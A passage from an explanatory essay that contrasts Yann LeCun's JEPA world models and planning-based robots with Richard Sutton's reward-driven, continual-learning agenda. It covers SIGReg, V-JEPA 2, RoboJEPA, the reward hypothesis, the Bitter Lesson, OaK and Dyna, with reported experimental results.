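where $x$ is the video with patches missing, $y$ is the full video, and $\Delta$ tells the predictor $P$ which patches to fill in. The first encoder, $E_\theta$, learns in the normal way. The second, $E_{\bar\theta}$, supplies the targets, and its parameters are a running average of the first one's. The stop-gradient, written sg, prevents training from adjusting the targets directly to make them easier to predict. The targets therefore change only slowly, and the two sides of the comparison can't simply slide together towards a constant. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that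 the theory behind it is limited, because the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

A newer remedy is SIGReg, which, as LeCun's slides explain, he and Randall Balestriero introduced in a 2025 method called LeJEPA. LeWorldModel uses it as the second term of its training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

Here $Z$ is a batch of representations and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. SIGReg pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with equal spread in every direction. Checking this directly is hard because each representation has 192 numbers. SIGReg therefore picks 1,024 random directions and projects all the representations onto each, which gives one number per representation. For each direction, it measures how far those numbers depart from a standard bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold,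 two distributions that match in every such projection are the same. If the encoder collapses, every projection is a single spike, and the penalty is large.

LeWorldModel is simpler to tune than PLDM, the earlier method for training such a model from raw pixels, because it has one weight to set instead of six. It has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It beat PLDM on the block-pushing task but did worse on the easiest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that this simple world has too little variety for its representations to fit a 192-dimensional bell curve. However, the dot's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel's representations as from PLDM's, so the problem may be in the predictor or the planner.

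Researchers can also avoid collapse by keeping a pretrained encoder fixed. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this with DINOv2, a self-supervised image model. The predictor can then use only the information that DINOv2 represents.

### Why he rejects language models

Language models learn by the method LeCun has advocated for years, but he told Manyika he hadn't expected its main success to come in text. He had been working for at least ten years on video prediction, which turned out to be much harder than predicting text. He hoped that a system trained this way would learn that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently.

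His first objection to language models is that predicting every detail of the input works for words but not for noisy data from cameras and sensors. He also says that a pure language model has no world model it can use to search for an answer, and that it produces its output token by token without first working out the consequences. Some systems generate many answers and use a second network to pick the best. He accepts this as a form of search but doesn't count these systems as pure language models. Finally, he objects to training models on answers written by experts, because people can ask an unlimited number of questions, and when one falls outside the training set, "you get nonsense."

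The last objection has held up least well. In his slides, LeCun himself credits AI with writing code, winning at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proving theorems, and a new theorem isn't among the answers that experts wrote down. He puts more weight on the contrast with physical skill. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table without training, while the systems that pass bar exams can do neither. This contrast counts against language models, but it favours JEPA only if JEPA does better with video and robots.

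### What video prediction teaches about physics

Psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test of V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model was shown pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and an answer counted as correct when the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. V-JEPA averaged 98 per cent on one benchmark, 66 on a second and 62 on a third.

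VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored close to chance, as did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models that accept video. The comparison with the language models is weak evidence today, because both are old and because they had to say in words which video was impossible, while V-JEPA only had to make a larger prediction error on it. V-JEPA did well on tests of whether objects persist when hidden, but on one benchmark it was no better than an untrained network at judging collisions, solidity or changes of colour.

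A harder benchmark, IntPhys2, adds moving cameras and changing light. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) tested three V-JEPA models on it. The models scored between 50 and 54 per cent, compared with about 96 for people. A model trained on only the 472 hours of video that three young children recorded with head-mounted cameras scored 50. A V-JEPA 2 model trained on 1.7 million hours, more than 3,000 times as much, scored only 52.

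This is a problem for LeCun's argument that a child's eyes take in enough data to explain what the child knows, though not a decisive one, because 472 hours is about 3 per cent of the waking time he counted for a four-year-old. But Su and colleagues suspect that what is missing is action, since children can compare what they see with how they have just moved. LeCun's programme does include actions, though V-JEPA 2 uses them only after its encoder is trained.

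### Robots that plan from a photograph

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then froze it. They trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. This data included failed attempts, and the researchers used no rewards or task descriptions. They then tested the system on arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the data, running each task ten times in each laboratory.

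The arm always reached a target position. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent and the box in 65 per cent. Octo, a model trained by imitation, succeeded in 15 per cent of trials or fewer on each of those four tasks. For picking and placing, V-JEPA 2 needed two intermediate photographs as well as the final one, and switched between them on a fixed schedule. The researchers also had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked.

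In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate photographs. They trained their largest predictor, which has 8 billion parameters, on 6,692 hours of robot actions, over 100 times as many hours as V-JEPA 2. They tested it on a real robot arm alongside two well-known models trained by imitation, π0-FAST and π0.5. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

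| Task | RoboJEPA, 4 billion | RoboJEPA, 8 billion | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 60 | 67 | 22 | 5 |
| Lift an object | 30 | 50 | 12 | 0 |
| Pick and place | 21 | 27 | 40 | 53 |

RoboJEPA did better on the short tasks, and the imitators did better on the long one. Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because the imitators received written instructions instead of a photograph, and "lift" is a rare word in their training data. The trend with size is more informative. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often dropped the object. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until it had been trained with about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations.

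Prediction error fell as computing power increased, following a curve that the researchers fitted to the smaller models and used to forecast the error of the larger ones. The curve suggests that RoboJEPA is already close to the lowest error it can reach with its present data and training method.

Some researchers have kept the encoder but dropped the planner. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes one such system, JEPA-VLA, which feeds V-JEPA's representations into a policy that chooses actions directly. If this approach works best, LeCun would be right about how machines should learn to see but wrong that they should choose actions by planning.

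### Planning against reinforcement learning on the same data

Octo and the π models learn by imitation, so the robot results don't show whether planning is better than RL. The DINO-WM experiments come closer to testing that. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on recorded attempts without rewards and compared it with DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two world models from RL research, trained on the same recordings. On the block-pushing task, DINO-WM succeeded 90 per cent of the time, DreamerV3 30 per cent and TD-MPC2 never. But as *stable-worldmodel* (2026) explains, TD-MPC2 learns its world model jointly with a reward predictor and a value function. Without rewards it lacks much of the signal it was designed to learn from, so its score of zero is weak evidence about RL in its normal setting.

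*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, again including LeCun, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It trained PLDM, the planner mentioned earlier, and five other methods on the same recordings of a dot moving through two rooms joined by a door. Three of the five were RL methods that practised reaching goals picked from the recordings, much as hindsight replay does. The fourth, HILP, was also an RL method, but it learned to move in any given direction through its space of representations. The fifth was plain imitation. The dot often passed through the door in one dataset but never did in the other, although the test still required it. The figures are percentages of successful trials.

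| Method | Good data | No trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP (RL) | 100 | 100 |
| HIQL (RL) | 96 | 26 |
| GCIQL (RL) | 94 | 22 |
| Contrastive RL | 89 | 15 |
| Imitation | 86 | 8 |
| PLDM (planning) | 80 | 34 |

Planning performed worst of all the methods when good data was plentiful. When the data lacked the crucial step, it outperformed every method except HILP, which learns representations in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them. The planner could combine what it had learned about movement in each room, whereas most of the RL policies had never been trained to reach a goal on the other side of the wall. Planning also performed best with very little data, succeeding almost half the time after training on a few thousand recorded steps.

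The clearest result in LeCun's favour came from tests in unfamiliar mazes. Sobal and colleagues trained all six methods on random movements in as few as five mazes, then tested them in mazes with different walls. Only the planner navigated these reliably, although every method could master a single fixed maze. The planner could also take on a new task without retraining. When the researchers reversed the sign of its objective, it moved away from a given position instead of toward it, and it escaped a pursuer better than HILP did.

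These experiments support LeCun's claim that a learned model adapts to new situations better than a stored policy. But they don't test the main strength of RL, because none of the methods could collect its own experience. The worlds were simple, and planning took about 100 times as long as running a policy.

### How far ahead can it plan?

LeWorldModel plans 25 movements ahead. In the tests for which Assran and colleagues report settings, V-JEPA 2 planned one action ahead. Longer plans are harder because small errors build up each time the predictor works from its own output, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

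LeCun's answer is the hierarchy in his Paris example, but none of the robots described here uses one. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) takes a step toward this by having a JEPA planner choose among learned skills instead of individual movements. Better training also helps. Zholus and colleagues found that when models had practised predicting only two steps from their own output, larger ones planned no more reliably around an obstacle than smaller ones. After the last phase of training extended this to ten steps, performance rose steadily with computing power.

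### Are video generators really a dead end?

LeCun says a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator. His best-known argument, that predicting pixels gives blurry images, applies to models that output a single best guess. Diffusion models, which now generate most synthetic video, instead pick one possible future at random, and the result can be sharp. LeCun acknowledges in his slides that such models can represent many futures, so his argument against them must be that they waste computation and plan poorly.

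Assran and colleagues tested this with Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, which they adapted to the same robot data. On the same graphics processor, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. Cosmos never managed to pick up and place an object, whereas V-JEPA 2 did so in 80 per cent of trials with a cup and 50 per cent with a box. Zhou and colleagues had similar trouble with an earlier generator, whose images looked realistic but changed in physically impossible ways from one step to the next, though they said better generators might fix this. Both comparisons used generators from 2025 or before, so they don't show how LeCun's models would fare against current ones.

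His own models also have a version of the blur problem. RoboJEPA's predictor outputs one prediction for each action. If a cup might fall to the left or to the right, that prediction has to be a compromise between the two, unless the encoder leaves out the direction, which a robot needs in order to catch the cup. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) mentions a variant of JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes, but its developers had tested it only on toy problems.

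### Who supplies the goal and the experience?

LeCun's planner needs a cost function, much as a reinforcement learner needs a reward. In most of these systems, the cost is the distance to a photograph of the finished task, so somebody has to set up the finished scene first. Zholus and colleagues made their photographs by moving the arm through a set motion and placing the object by hand. The distance can also be misleading, because two images may have similar representations even when it is hard to get from one scene to the other.

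Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, replaced the distance with a learned score for how likely a candidate plan is, given the goal. On a real robot arm, this completed 85 of 100 trials when the goal was given as a photograph, compared with 60 using the distance, and 94 when it was given as typed instructions. So a machine can learn a better cost function without rewards, and with typed instructions nobody has to stage the result for a photograph, though a person still has to choose the goal.

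The experience also comes from outside. People operated the arm that produced V-JEPA 2's robot data, and Zhou and colleagues say that DINO-WM depends on recordings that cover enough of what can happen. They suggest that future versions could explore and update themselves. LeCun's rule for failed plans would be one way to do that, since each failure reveals an error in the machine's model. None of the planners described here follows the rule. Their parameters stay fixed after training, so a robot that drops the cup will make the same prediction if it tries again in the same situation.

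## Why does Sutton put learning from reward first?

People choose the goal for LeCun's planners and supply most of their experience. Sutton builds his case on these two things, arguing that a machine without a goal has no standard for judging what it learns, and that only its own experience can teach it enough. He has supported this with several independent arguments of varying strength.

### Can a single number express any goal?

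Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that anything we mean by a goal or purpose can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues point out that if one also accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, anyone who solves RL has solved AI. Sutton told the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) that he took many years to become comfortable with the idea. When a person seems to want both an expensive car and a nice home, Sutton thinks the person has only one goal, reward, and that the world forces a choice between ways of getting it.

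Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that animals and useful machines have several conflicting goals. Designers usually combine such goals into a weighted sum, which rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose a kitchen robot has three ways to tidy up, scored for cleanliness and quiet. The first scores 10 and 0, the second 0 and 10, and the third 4 and 4. If cleanliness has weight $w$ and quiet has weight $1-w$, the totals are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third option, even if the household wants at least 3 of each.

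This example is an objection to weighted sums, but not to all single-number rewards. A reward given at the end of the evening, equal to the lower of the two scores, would make the compromise the best choice. Vamplew and colleagues give a harder case, in which one goal takes absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. They say no single number can represent that ordering.

David Abel and colleagues found another kind of limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience. Suppose the robot must use one hand for cups and the other for plates, but may choose which. For both arrangements to earn the most reward, a Markov reward must make the two hands equally good for cups and equally good for plates. Using the left hand for everything then earns just as much, although the rule forbids it.

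Bowling and colleagues, who include Abel, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences among histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A suitable reward exists if and only if the worth $u$ of every history satisfies

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. They proved that this is possible exactly when the preferences obey five axioms:

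1. The agent can compare any two prospects, though it may be indifferent between them.
2. Its preferences never run in a circle.
3. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two prospects doesn't change which one it prefers.
4. For any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
5. Putting the same step in front of two histories may weaken the preference between them, by the factor $\gamma(t)$, but can't reverse it.

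The rule about hands breaks the fifth axiom, because using the left hand for cups reverses the preference about plates. A simple remedy is to include in the robot's state a memory of which hand it used, so that the reward can depend on that memory.

Limits on risk are harder to accommodate. Suppose the robot must tidy as fast as it can while breaking, on average, at most one cup in a hundred evenings. A careless method that breaks two is unacceptable. But if a coin toss gives the robot a safe job on half of all evenings, using the careless method on the rest breaks only one cup per hundred evenings on average, so it becomes the better choice. This breaks the third axiom. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that using several rewards at once can express a much wider range of goals, though Bowling and colleagues note that this means giving up at least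 one axiom.

A single reward therefore works for goals with consistent trade-offs but fails for some goals with strict limits. LeCun's design has the same difficulty if its guardrails are absolute limits instead of penalties added to the cost function. Abel remains wary of the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas. The paper also lists the habit of treating learning as the search for a finished solution instead of continuing adaptation, which Sutton criticizes too.

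### Does intelligence come from pursuing reward?

The reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote with three other researchers at DeepMind, goes further and proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, predict future mess from conversation and persuade children to make less of it. The paper argues that the choice of reward hardly matters, since even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, use vehicles and found a company.

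"Reward Is Enough", which Sutton co-wrote, argues that reward maximization explains features of perception and language that training on a fixed dataset misses. Mistaking a crocodile for a log matters more to a swimmer than to someone walking past, and an agent can turn its head for a second look if the information is worth the effort. A salesperson chooses words for their effect on a customer. No collection of text covers every situation in which people will need language, such as the arrival of a new disease, so an agent must sometimes learn from experience what works.

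Silver and colleagues also argue that unsupervised learning can't be enough, because it may help an agent understand what it observes but gives no principle for choosing actions. This is correct, but it doesn't refute LeCun, who adds a cost function and a planner to his predictive model. Silver and colleagues' main hypothesis concerns only what an agent maximises, and they say it leaves open how the agent works. Sutton told Hanson that reward is enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". A planner that reliably minimised its cost would therefore count as a reward maximiser.

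The paper's second conjecture, which concerns the solution, is that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would develop general intelligence. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and accept that learning will fail in some environments. Their evidence came from AlphaZero, Atari games and a robot that learned to grasp objects, all in settings far narrower than the world an animal faces.

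Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim was almost too vague to mean anything, and that Silver and colleagues repeated it instead of offering specific evidence. The objection has some merit. If an environment rewards only agents that can see, then any successful agent in it can see, by definition. Silver and colleagues concede that a designer could induce any behaviour with a reward made for it. Their more interesting claim is that many simple rewards would lead to much the same abilities. Researchers could test this claim, but the examples in the paper don't come close to testing it.

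Others objected to the hypothesis's picture of the mind. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, compared the hypothesis to radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by rewards and punishments without reference to thought. Sutton answers that RL researchers study what happens inside the agent, including its value function and its model of the world. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward could produce knowledge, imitation and some use of language, but they doubt it could account for how people use language, for instance when trying to persuade a listener without losing their trust.

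### Can a machine have knowledge before it has a goal?

Sutton argues against starting from a language model because he thinks prior knowledge must be a first guess at some truth. In RL, the right action is the one that brings the most reward, so a guess about it can be wrong. A language model trained only on text has no goal, so in his view none of its replies can be right or wrong, and its training can't have given it a first guess at the right reply.

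Patel answered that a language model can predict what a user will say next if asked. Sutton replied that this isn't a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the real answer won't surprise the model or change it. Patel pointed out that models often notice a mistake halfway through a problem and try another approach. Sutton meant lasting changes to the network, and he is right that these don't happen in ordinary use. But that is an objection to stopping learning after training, and it doesn't show that the model learned nothing useful during training.

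Mathematics is a difficult case for Sutton's argument. When Patel mentioned models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that such a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He said mathematics is closer to ordinary planning because the rules are known, while in the physical world an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions. If a model can have a goal in mathematics, the lack of one isn't a permanent defect of language models. Developers can add a goal after pretraining, and the model's habits then produce guesses that a checker can test.

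Patel developed this reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He granted that pretraining teaches a model what a person would be likely to say, but he cared more about whether this helps the model learn from real outcomes later. He argued that it clearly does, because nobody could have trained a model from scratch to win Olympiad gold by RL alone. He compared Sutton's objection to telling someone pasteurising milk to stop heating it because people will drink it cold. The arithmetic of rewards in the second section supports Patel, because a model that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from its rewards.

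Patel also described imitation as RL in which each attempt is one token long and the model earns more reward the better it predicts the next word. The calculations are very similar, but this doesn't answer Sutton's objection, because the model's guess has no effect on what it sees next, and the reward measures how well the guess matches what a writer wrote, not whether the writer was right. Patel accepts this last point, but his case depends on pretraining being useful, whatever it is called.

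Another reason Sutton refuses to start from human knowledge is how researchers behave. He told Patel that doing so need not cause harm in principle, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this is because people become attached to the knowledge they put in and lose to those who use methods that scale.

By 2026 Sutton's tone had softened. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, and that the big disagreement was over models that stop learning afterwards. This objection is much narrower than the one Sutton put to Patel, and more convincing.

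### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's distrust of human knowledge comes from his reading of the field's history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in what researchers know. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, this time combined with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods defeated systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

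In each case, Sutton wrote, building in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from a rival approach based on search and learning. He said both seem to scale without limit. He wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

The essay doesn't single out learning from reward. Of Sutton's four main examples, only Go gave a large role to learning from wins and losses. The chess program that beat Kasparov relied on search, and the speech and vision systems learned mainly from recordings and images that people had labelled. LeCun could cite the essay in support of his own approach, since his machine would learn a model and then search through its predictions. Convolution, one of the few built-in structures that Sutton says modern vision systems keep, is also the basis of LeCun's best-known work.

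Sutton told Sequoia Capital that large language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, though many people read the essay as an argument for making them larger. They succeeded because their builders found a way to use enormous amounts of computation, with little need to encode grammar or facts by hand. But they learn from text that people wrote, and he expects its finite supply to limit them. He expects systems that learn from experience to then overtake them, which would be another example of the lesson.

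The second half of this verdict stretches the essay's meaning. In 2019 Sutton warned researchers against building their own ideas of space, objects or chess into programs. A language model learns its own representations from text, which is closer to what he recommended. The limited supply of text is a separate problem, which matters only to the extent that models can't get new data in other ways. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

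Patel gives a better version of the argument in his reflections. Language models use most of their computing power to answer users, and they learn nothing from it. Even RL with verifiable rewards relies on exercises that people designed to teach chosen skills. Both are serious weaknesses if the aim is to turn computation into knowledge as efficiently as possible. Patel still thinks human text may be a necessary stage. He borrows a comparison with fossil fuels, which will run out but which people needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

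Silver and Sutton set out the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They predicted that agents would soon improve mainly through their own interaction with the world, which would eventually produce far more data than humans supply. Such an agent would learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation, and it would act through computers and machines as well as words. Its rewards would come from measured consequences, so a health assistant might be rewarded based on a user's heart rate and hours of sleep rather than an expert's opinion of its advice. People would still choose which measurements counted, so these agents would depend on people for their goals much as LeCun's do.

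### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis gives a reason never to stop learning. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. No agent can store the best response to every situation, so it must rely on approximations, and the most useful approximation depends on where the agent is. A robot that moves to a new kitchen should use its limited memory for the cupboards and people there, and can forget the details of the old one.

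*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that no network is large enough to escape this problem, because an agent is part of its environment and therefore always smaller than it. Javed made a similar point to Sequoia Capital, saying that if two of the largest AI systems in the world are equally complex, neither can contain a full model of the other.

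Sutton applies this to ordinary work. New employees become useful by learning about their particular clients and colleagues, which no one could have taught them beforehand. He says the hope behind language models is that an agent can learn everything in advance. Patel agrees that the models' inability to learn on the job is a serious gap, but suggests that developers might close it without starting over. Models already pick up new information within a conversation, and a future model might learn to retrain itself on what it has seen. He says the simplest version, training on every token the model observes, reportedly doesn't work well.

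Javed accepted that some products update a model's parameters from use, such as Cursor's code-completion tool. But Cursor pools data from many users and updates one shared model, whereas he wants each user to be able to teach a separate copy. To show how far individual adaptation can go, he described people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet.

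The hypothesis also explains why Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates such data is tiny compared with the world, he says, so it will leave out things that matter, such as wear in a robot's motors or what another person is thinking. Javed adds that somebody has to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does, a company would first need experts who understood the problem well enough to simulate it.

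Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected that some self-driving car companies had trained mostly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that their engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it, and asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. He and Sutton accept simulated practice, but they want the agent to learn its own simulator, also called a transition model, and to correct it when its predictions fail.

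Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts their hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that deep networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, the world may be easier to capture than they think. Both hypotheses could be partly true, since a network might learn general physics once and still have to learn where a particular family keeps its cups.

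Even if the big world hypothesis is right, it supports continual learning, not reward in particular. A system that kept updating its video predictions as it moved around would learn continually without needing reward. The hypothesis counts equally against today's language models in ordinary use and against LeCun's robots, whose parameters stay fixed after training.

### Sutton's agent

The agent Sutton described to Patel has four parts, all of which keep learning while it works. Three are the policy, value function and transition model described in the first section. The fourth, perception, turns the stream of sensations into a representation of the current state. Sutton would also give the agent some reward for understanding its environment better.

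An agent with only these four parts might still plan one muscle movement at a time. Sutton's OaK architecture, short for Options and Knowledge, is meant to let it think in larger steps that it has discovered for itself. He presented it in a 2025 talk, *The OaK Architecture*. For the robot with the cup, it would work like this:

1. The robot finds features, which are numbers computed from its sensations. One might be high whenever its fingers have closed around something. It keeps building new features from old ones and ranks them by how useful they prove.
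2. For each highly ranked feature, it sets itself a subproblem: to make that feature high without losing too much ordinary reward on the way.
3. It learns an option for each subproblem. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "reach and close the fingers until they hold something".
4. It learns a model of each option, which predicts the state in which the option will end and the reward the robot will collect meanwhile.
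5. It plans with these models, comparing whole options instead of single movements.

The planning step improves the value function by the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o} \Big[\, r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\, V(s') \Big]$$

where $r(s,o)$ is the reward expected while option $o$ runs from state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,o)$ is the probability that it ends in state $s'$, reduced by a discount for the time it takes. One such update can cover a tenth of a second or an entire flight between cities. The results show the robot which features and options were worth having, and it drops the others and looks for replacements.

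OaK also addresses the scarcity of reward. A robot rewarded only once the kitchen is clean can practise on many subproblems before then. The design uses prediction at nearly every stage, and reward mainly determines what is worth predicting and pursuing.

### Why continual learning is hard

Nobody has built a full version of OaK. Sutton said in 2026 that he has "a vision and inklings" of how to carry out each step. The Alberta Plan, a 12-step research programme that he and his colleagues published in 2022, puts continual deep learning at step two. He considers it almost the most important step because the others depend on it. Present networks are bad at continual learning because they forget old skills when they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting) and over time become worse at learning anything new (loss of plasticity).

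Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. In a 2023 version of the work, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. In the *Nature* paper, they found the same decline across many network designs and training settings, and in RL problems.

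Their remedy, continual backpropagation, trains the network as usual but also keeps resetting a small fraction of its least-used units to random values. A network starts with varied, random parameters, and ordinary training gradually reduces that variety. The resets restore it, and further training determines which of the new units are useful. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn. The experiments used networks that were small compared with language models, so they don't show that the method would work in a very large network.

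Resetting unused units doesn't by itself prevent forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" if every parameter has its own step size:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is one of the network's parameters, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha_i$ sets how far that parameter moves in response to a new example. The network would learn the step sizes too, keeping most of them tiny so that new examples don't overwrite what it has already learned. Sutton hopes to combine this with continual backpropagation over the next couple of years. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new language model from scratch to use the method, because a network must learn its step sizes along with everything else.

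Other recent results suggest that the problem remains unsolved. *The World Is Bigger!* tests how well an agent can keep finding new things to learn. Standard deep networks struggled to do this, while deep linear networks, which can represent much less, did better as they grew larger. Jeen gave several RL agents 250,000 more steps of experience after their initial training, and none consistently improved on the performance it started with.

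The other missing piece is abstraction. Sutton said that there are "no instances" in the field of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, but LeCun's robots do both. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered itself, which none of LeCun's robots has. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, which he says is why large companies with products to sell are unlikely to pursue them.

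## Where do Sutton and LeCun agree, and what do they still dispute?

Sutton and LeCun both want a machine that learns a model of its world and plans with it. In a short essay, Sutton (2000) wrote that the purpose of much mental activity "can be considered to be the making of predictions", and proposed that much, if not most, of what people know consists of predictions.

The predictions Sutton had in mind depend on the present state, a way of behaving, and an outcome that determines when to check them. In his example, someone knows at noon that if she goes to the street corner, a bus will come within an hour. She could represent this by giving each ten-minute period until one o'clock a one-in-six chance of bringing the bus. But if no bus has come by 12:55, it is certain to come in the last five minutes, and the separate chances don't capture that. Sutton's simpler version is that if she waits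 at the corner until the bus comes, the time will then be one o'clock or earlier. A machine could test this by going to the corner and waiting, so no person has to judge whether its knowledge is correct.

A value function fits the same pattern, because it predicts how much reward will follow from a way of behaving. Sutton therefore doesn't treat prediction as a rival to RL. He told KDnuggets in 2017 that the first paper on temporal-difference learning was called "Learning to predict by the methods of temporal differences".

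KDnuggets asked Sutton about a criticism from LeCun. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, played millions of games a day, but LeCun had pointed out that nobody can run the real world faster than real time. Sutton didn't dispute this. He said LeCun would readily agree that the key was to learn from ordinary unsupervised data, and that in the near term both men would look to "prediction learning". The only question, he said, was whether to see this "more as an outgrowth of supervised learning or of reinforcement learning". He named systems that plan with a learned model as the next big step.

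LeCun wrote in his early slides that the essence of intelligence is the ability to predict. He also wrote that "Predicting a value function is not enough". Sutton could accept both statements, though the second sounds like a rejection of his approach, because his agent learns to predict its sensations as well as its rewards.

### How Dyna combines learning and planning

The same slides cite a 1991 paper by Sutton on Dyna, a design that LeCun summarised as "try things in your head before acting". Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, had already described Dyna as a single process that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. One version, Dyna-Q, stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. In its simplest form it works like this:

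1. The robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

3. It records in its model that this action in this state led to $r$ and $s'$.
4. It picks a state and action it has tried before, looks up in the model what would follow, and makes the same correction as if this had just happened. It repeats this step several times before its next real action.

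The bracket is a temporal-difference error like the one in the first section, except that it uses the value of the best available next action. Step 4 saves a lot of practice. Suppose the robot needs ten movements to lift the cup and all its estimates start at zero. The first success raises only the estimate for the tenth movement, because each earlier movement led to a state that still had a value of zero. Without a model, the robot would have to repeat the same movements successfully nine more times to raise the estimate for the first. With a model, it can update the estimates for all the earlier movements, working backward, before it tries again.

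Dyna also differs from LeCun's planners in when it plans. Sutton wrote in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* that no planning comes between perception and action. A Dyna robot rehearses to improve its stored reactions, then reacts. LeCun's machine searches for a plan when it has to act, so his summary of Dyna fits his own design better than Sutton's.

### Shared doubts about current systems

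LeCun also drew on RL in his 2022 design for an autonomous machine. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists RL, along with optimal control and cognitive science, among the fields whose ideas he combined.

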